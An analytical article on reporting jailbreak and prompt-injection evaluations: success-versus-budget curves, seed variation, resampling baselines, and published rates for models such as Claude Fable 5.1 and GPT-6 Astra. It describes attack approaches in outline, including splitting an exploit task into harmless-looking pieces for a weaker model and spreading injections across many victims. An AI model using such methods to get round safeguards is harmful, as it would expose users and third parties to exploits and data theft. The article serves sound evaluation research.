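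Beyer and colleagues also want papers to separate attacks that test one final prompt from attacks that put many responses to the judge. For the second kind, they recommend that people check the apparent successes. Together with the evidence on starting points and restarts, their advice suggests that a report should include:

- A curve of success against budget. If the evaluator records when each success came, one test at the largest budget provides the whole curve.
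- The source of the seed prompts, including whether someone selected them because they had worked before. Otherwise the search behind a warm start stays out of the count.
- The tuning done beforehand, and the models and requests used for it.
- The variation across random seeds. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each test with ten seeds and give confidence intervals, for example 521 ± 27 trillion operations for GCG to reach 50% success on one version of Tulu 3.
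- The stopping rule, which covers the limit on each run, the number of restarts and whether the search ends at its first success.
- A resampling baseline, in which the evaluator sends the unchanged request as many times as the attack calls the target.
- The technical set-up of the target model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable set-ups that included a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message it was 47%.

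An invented example shows that this needn't take much space:

> The search succeeded on 4% of 200 requests with one call, 15% with ten and 31% with 100. Over five random seeds, the 100-call success rate ranged from 27% to 35%. Sending each request unchanged 100 times succeeded on 12%. The search began from 20 public templates, and its developers had tuned it for two days on 50 other requests against an earlier version of the model. Each run stopped at its first success or after 100 calls, without restarts.

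This shows that the search raised the success rate 19 percentage points above that of plain repetition, and that the rate was still rising when the test ended.

### What developers and public institutes publish

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model since replaced by Fable 5.2, gives success rates at three attempt counts on a prompt-injection benchmark with 37 scenarios for AI agents. The testing company Gray Swan created the benchmark with AISI, model developers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

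| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

All three rates rise almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so fifteen attempts are too few to show whether or where the curves level off. According to the card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 of the attacks from public red-teaming competitions because they worked on several models. This makes them good warm starts, but they are fixed, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting them to Fable 5.1.

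Anthropic reports only five successes in 7,124 trials of Fable 5.1, four against the model itself and one against the older model that answers when a safety filter intervenes. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt is about 0.02% to 0.16%. That is enough to conclude that Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on this benchmark, but not to say whether it was three or twenty times as robust.

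The best result for another company's model was 9.2% at 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. This figure comes from a competitor's system card, and the test conditions differed between companies. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, and Anthropic understands that other companies' models were tested through public services that may include extra safeguards. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how Google DeepMind's models compare, and it can't replace a curve from the company's own tests.

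An earlier Anthropic card covered a much larger budget of up to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and no safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

For misuse in cyberattacks, Anthropic states a budget of 400 calls to the target for an automated attacker. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. A program can verify the result of each task, such as whether the attacker encrypted a set of files, so the test doesn't rely on a judge's impression of the text. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

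The hours needed per success also depend on what counts as a success. In 74 hours of testing, Trajectory Labs obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did obtain one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Counting those sessions gives 18.5 hours per success. Anthropic doesn't count them, partly because it expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

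For one set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a single refusal rate for each model, 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had one attempt, the success rate against Astra was at most 8.5%. After 15 independent attempts per request, it could still be 8.5% if the same requests succeeded every time, or as high as 74% if all requests were equally difficult. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but the refusal rates don't show how well Astra withstands repeated attacks.

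OpenAI also bases its claim that Astra is "significantly more robust" on several kinds of testing, including regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Regression tests show whether the developer has fixed known weaknesses. Only the new rounds can find others, so stating their search budget would make the claim much easier to assess.

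### Objections

The most practical objection is that large search budgets are expensive. At Fable 5.2's standard prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an attempt with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs about nine cents. Making 100 attempts on each of 200 requests would cost about $1,800, and making 10,000 attempts on each would cost about $176,000, not counting the attacker model and the judge. The most robust models cost the most to test, because few searches against them end early with a success.

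This is a good argument against requiring 10,000 attempts from every academic paper, but a weak one against requiring 100. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a software package. It forecasts success at larger budgets from about 100 attempts per request and gives a confidence interval.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own recommendations. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger test sets would exclude researchers with little computing power and slow everyone else down. They add that small tests are enough when the effect is large, citing an influential attack demonstrated on only 50 requests, and that machine learning has kept advancing despite flawed benchmarks.

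How large a test needs to be depends on the claim. If an attack breaks 45 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 78% to 97%, which is more than enough to refute a claim of near-perfect robustness. Supporting such a claim, or ranking two similar defences, usually requires a larger test. With 75 successes in 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate an interval of 42% to 58%, so a difference of five points between two defences could easily be chance.

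A second objection is that real attackers rarely get hundreds of attempts. Anthropic says attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. OpenAI has trained Astra to become more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, so an attacker's 50th attempt may face stricter refusals than the first. A curve measured without these controls overstates the risk from someone with one account.

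But account limits don't protect models with public weights, and they do little against an attacker who develops a prompt on another model first. In prompt injection, the attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Someone who sends a different malicious email to each of 1,000 people makes 1,000 attempts, although each victim's agent processes only one. At Fable 5.1's measured attack success rate of 0.07% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% if the attempts were independent. Anthropic's additional protections should lower that chance in its own products. Developers could address the objection by publishing one curve for the model alone and another for the whole system with its account controls on.

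The last objection is that one harmful answer in thousands may not matter, and for some requests this is right. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and found that the answers that actually came from the model contained only general, publicly available information. Counting them as successes would raise the attack success rate without showing any real danger. A rare harmful answer may also be useless to an attacker who can't recognize it. If one in 1,000 sets of instructions is correct and the attacker can't test them, the other 999 provide some protection.

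That protection disappears when success is easy to check, as it is for a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't. It also doesn't help when an agent acts immediately, because one successful injection can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Anthropic's scale for jailbreak severity accounts for some of this by measuring how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A success rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for rude jokes and far too high for an agent with access to a bank account, so developers should choose the largest budget they test according to the harm a single success could do.
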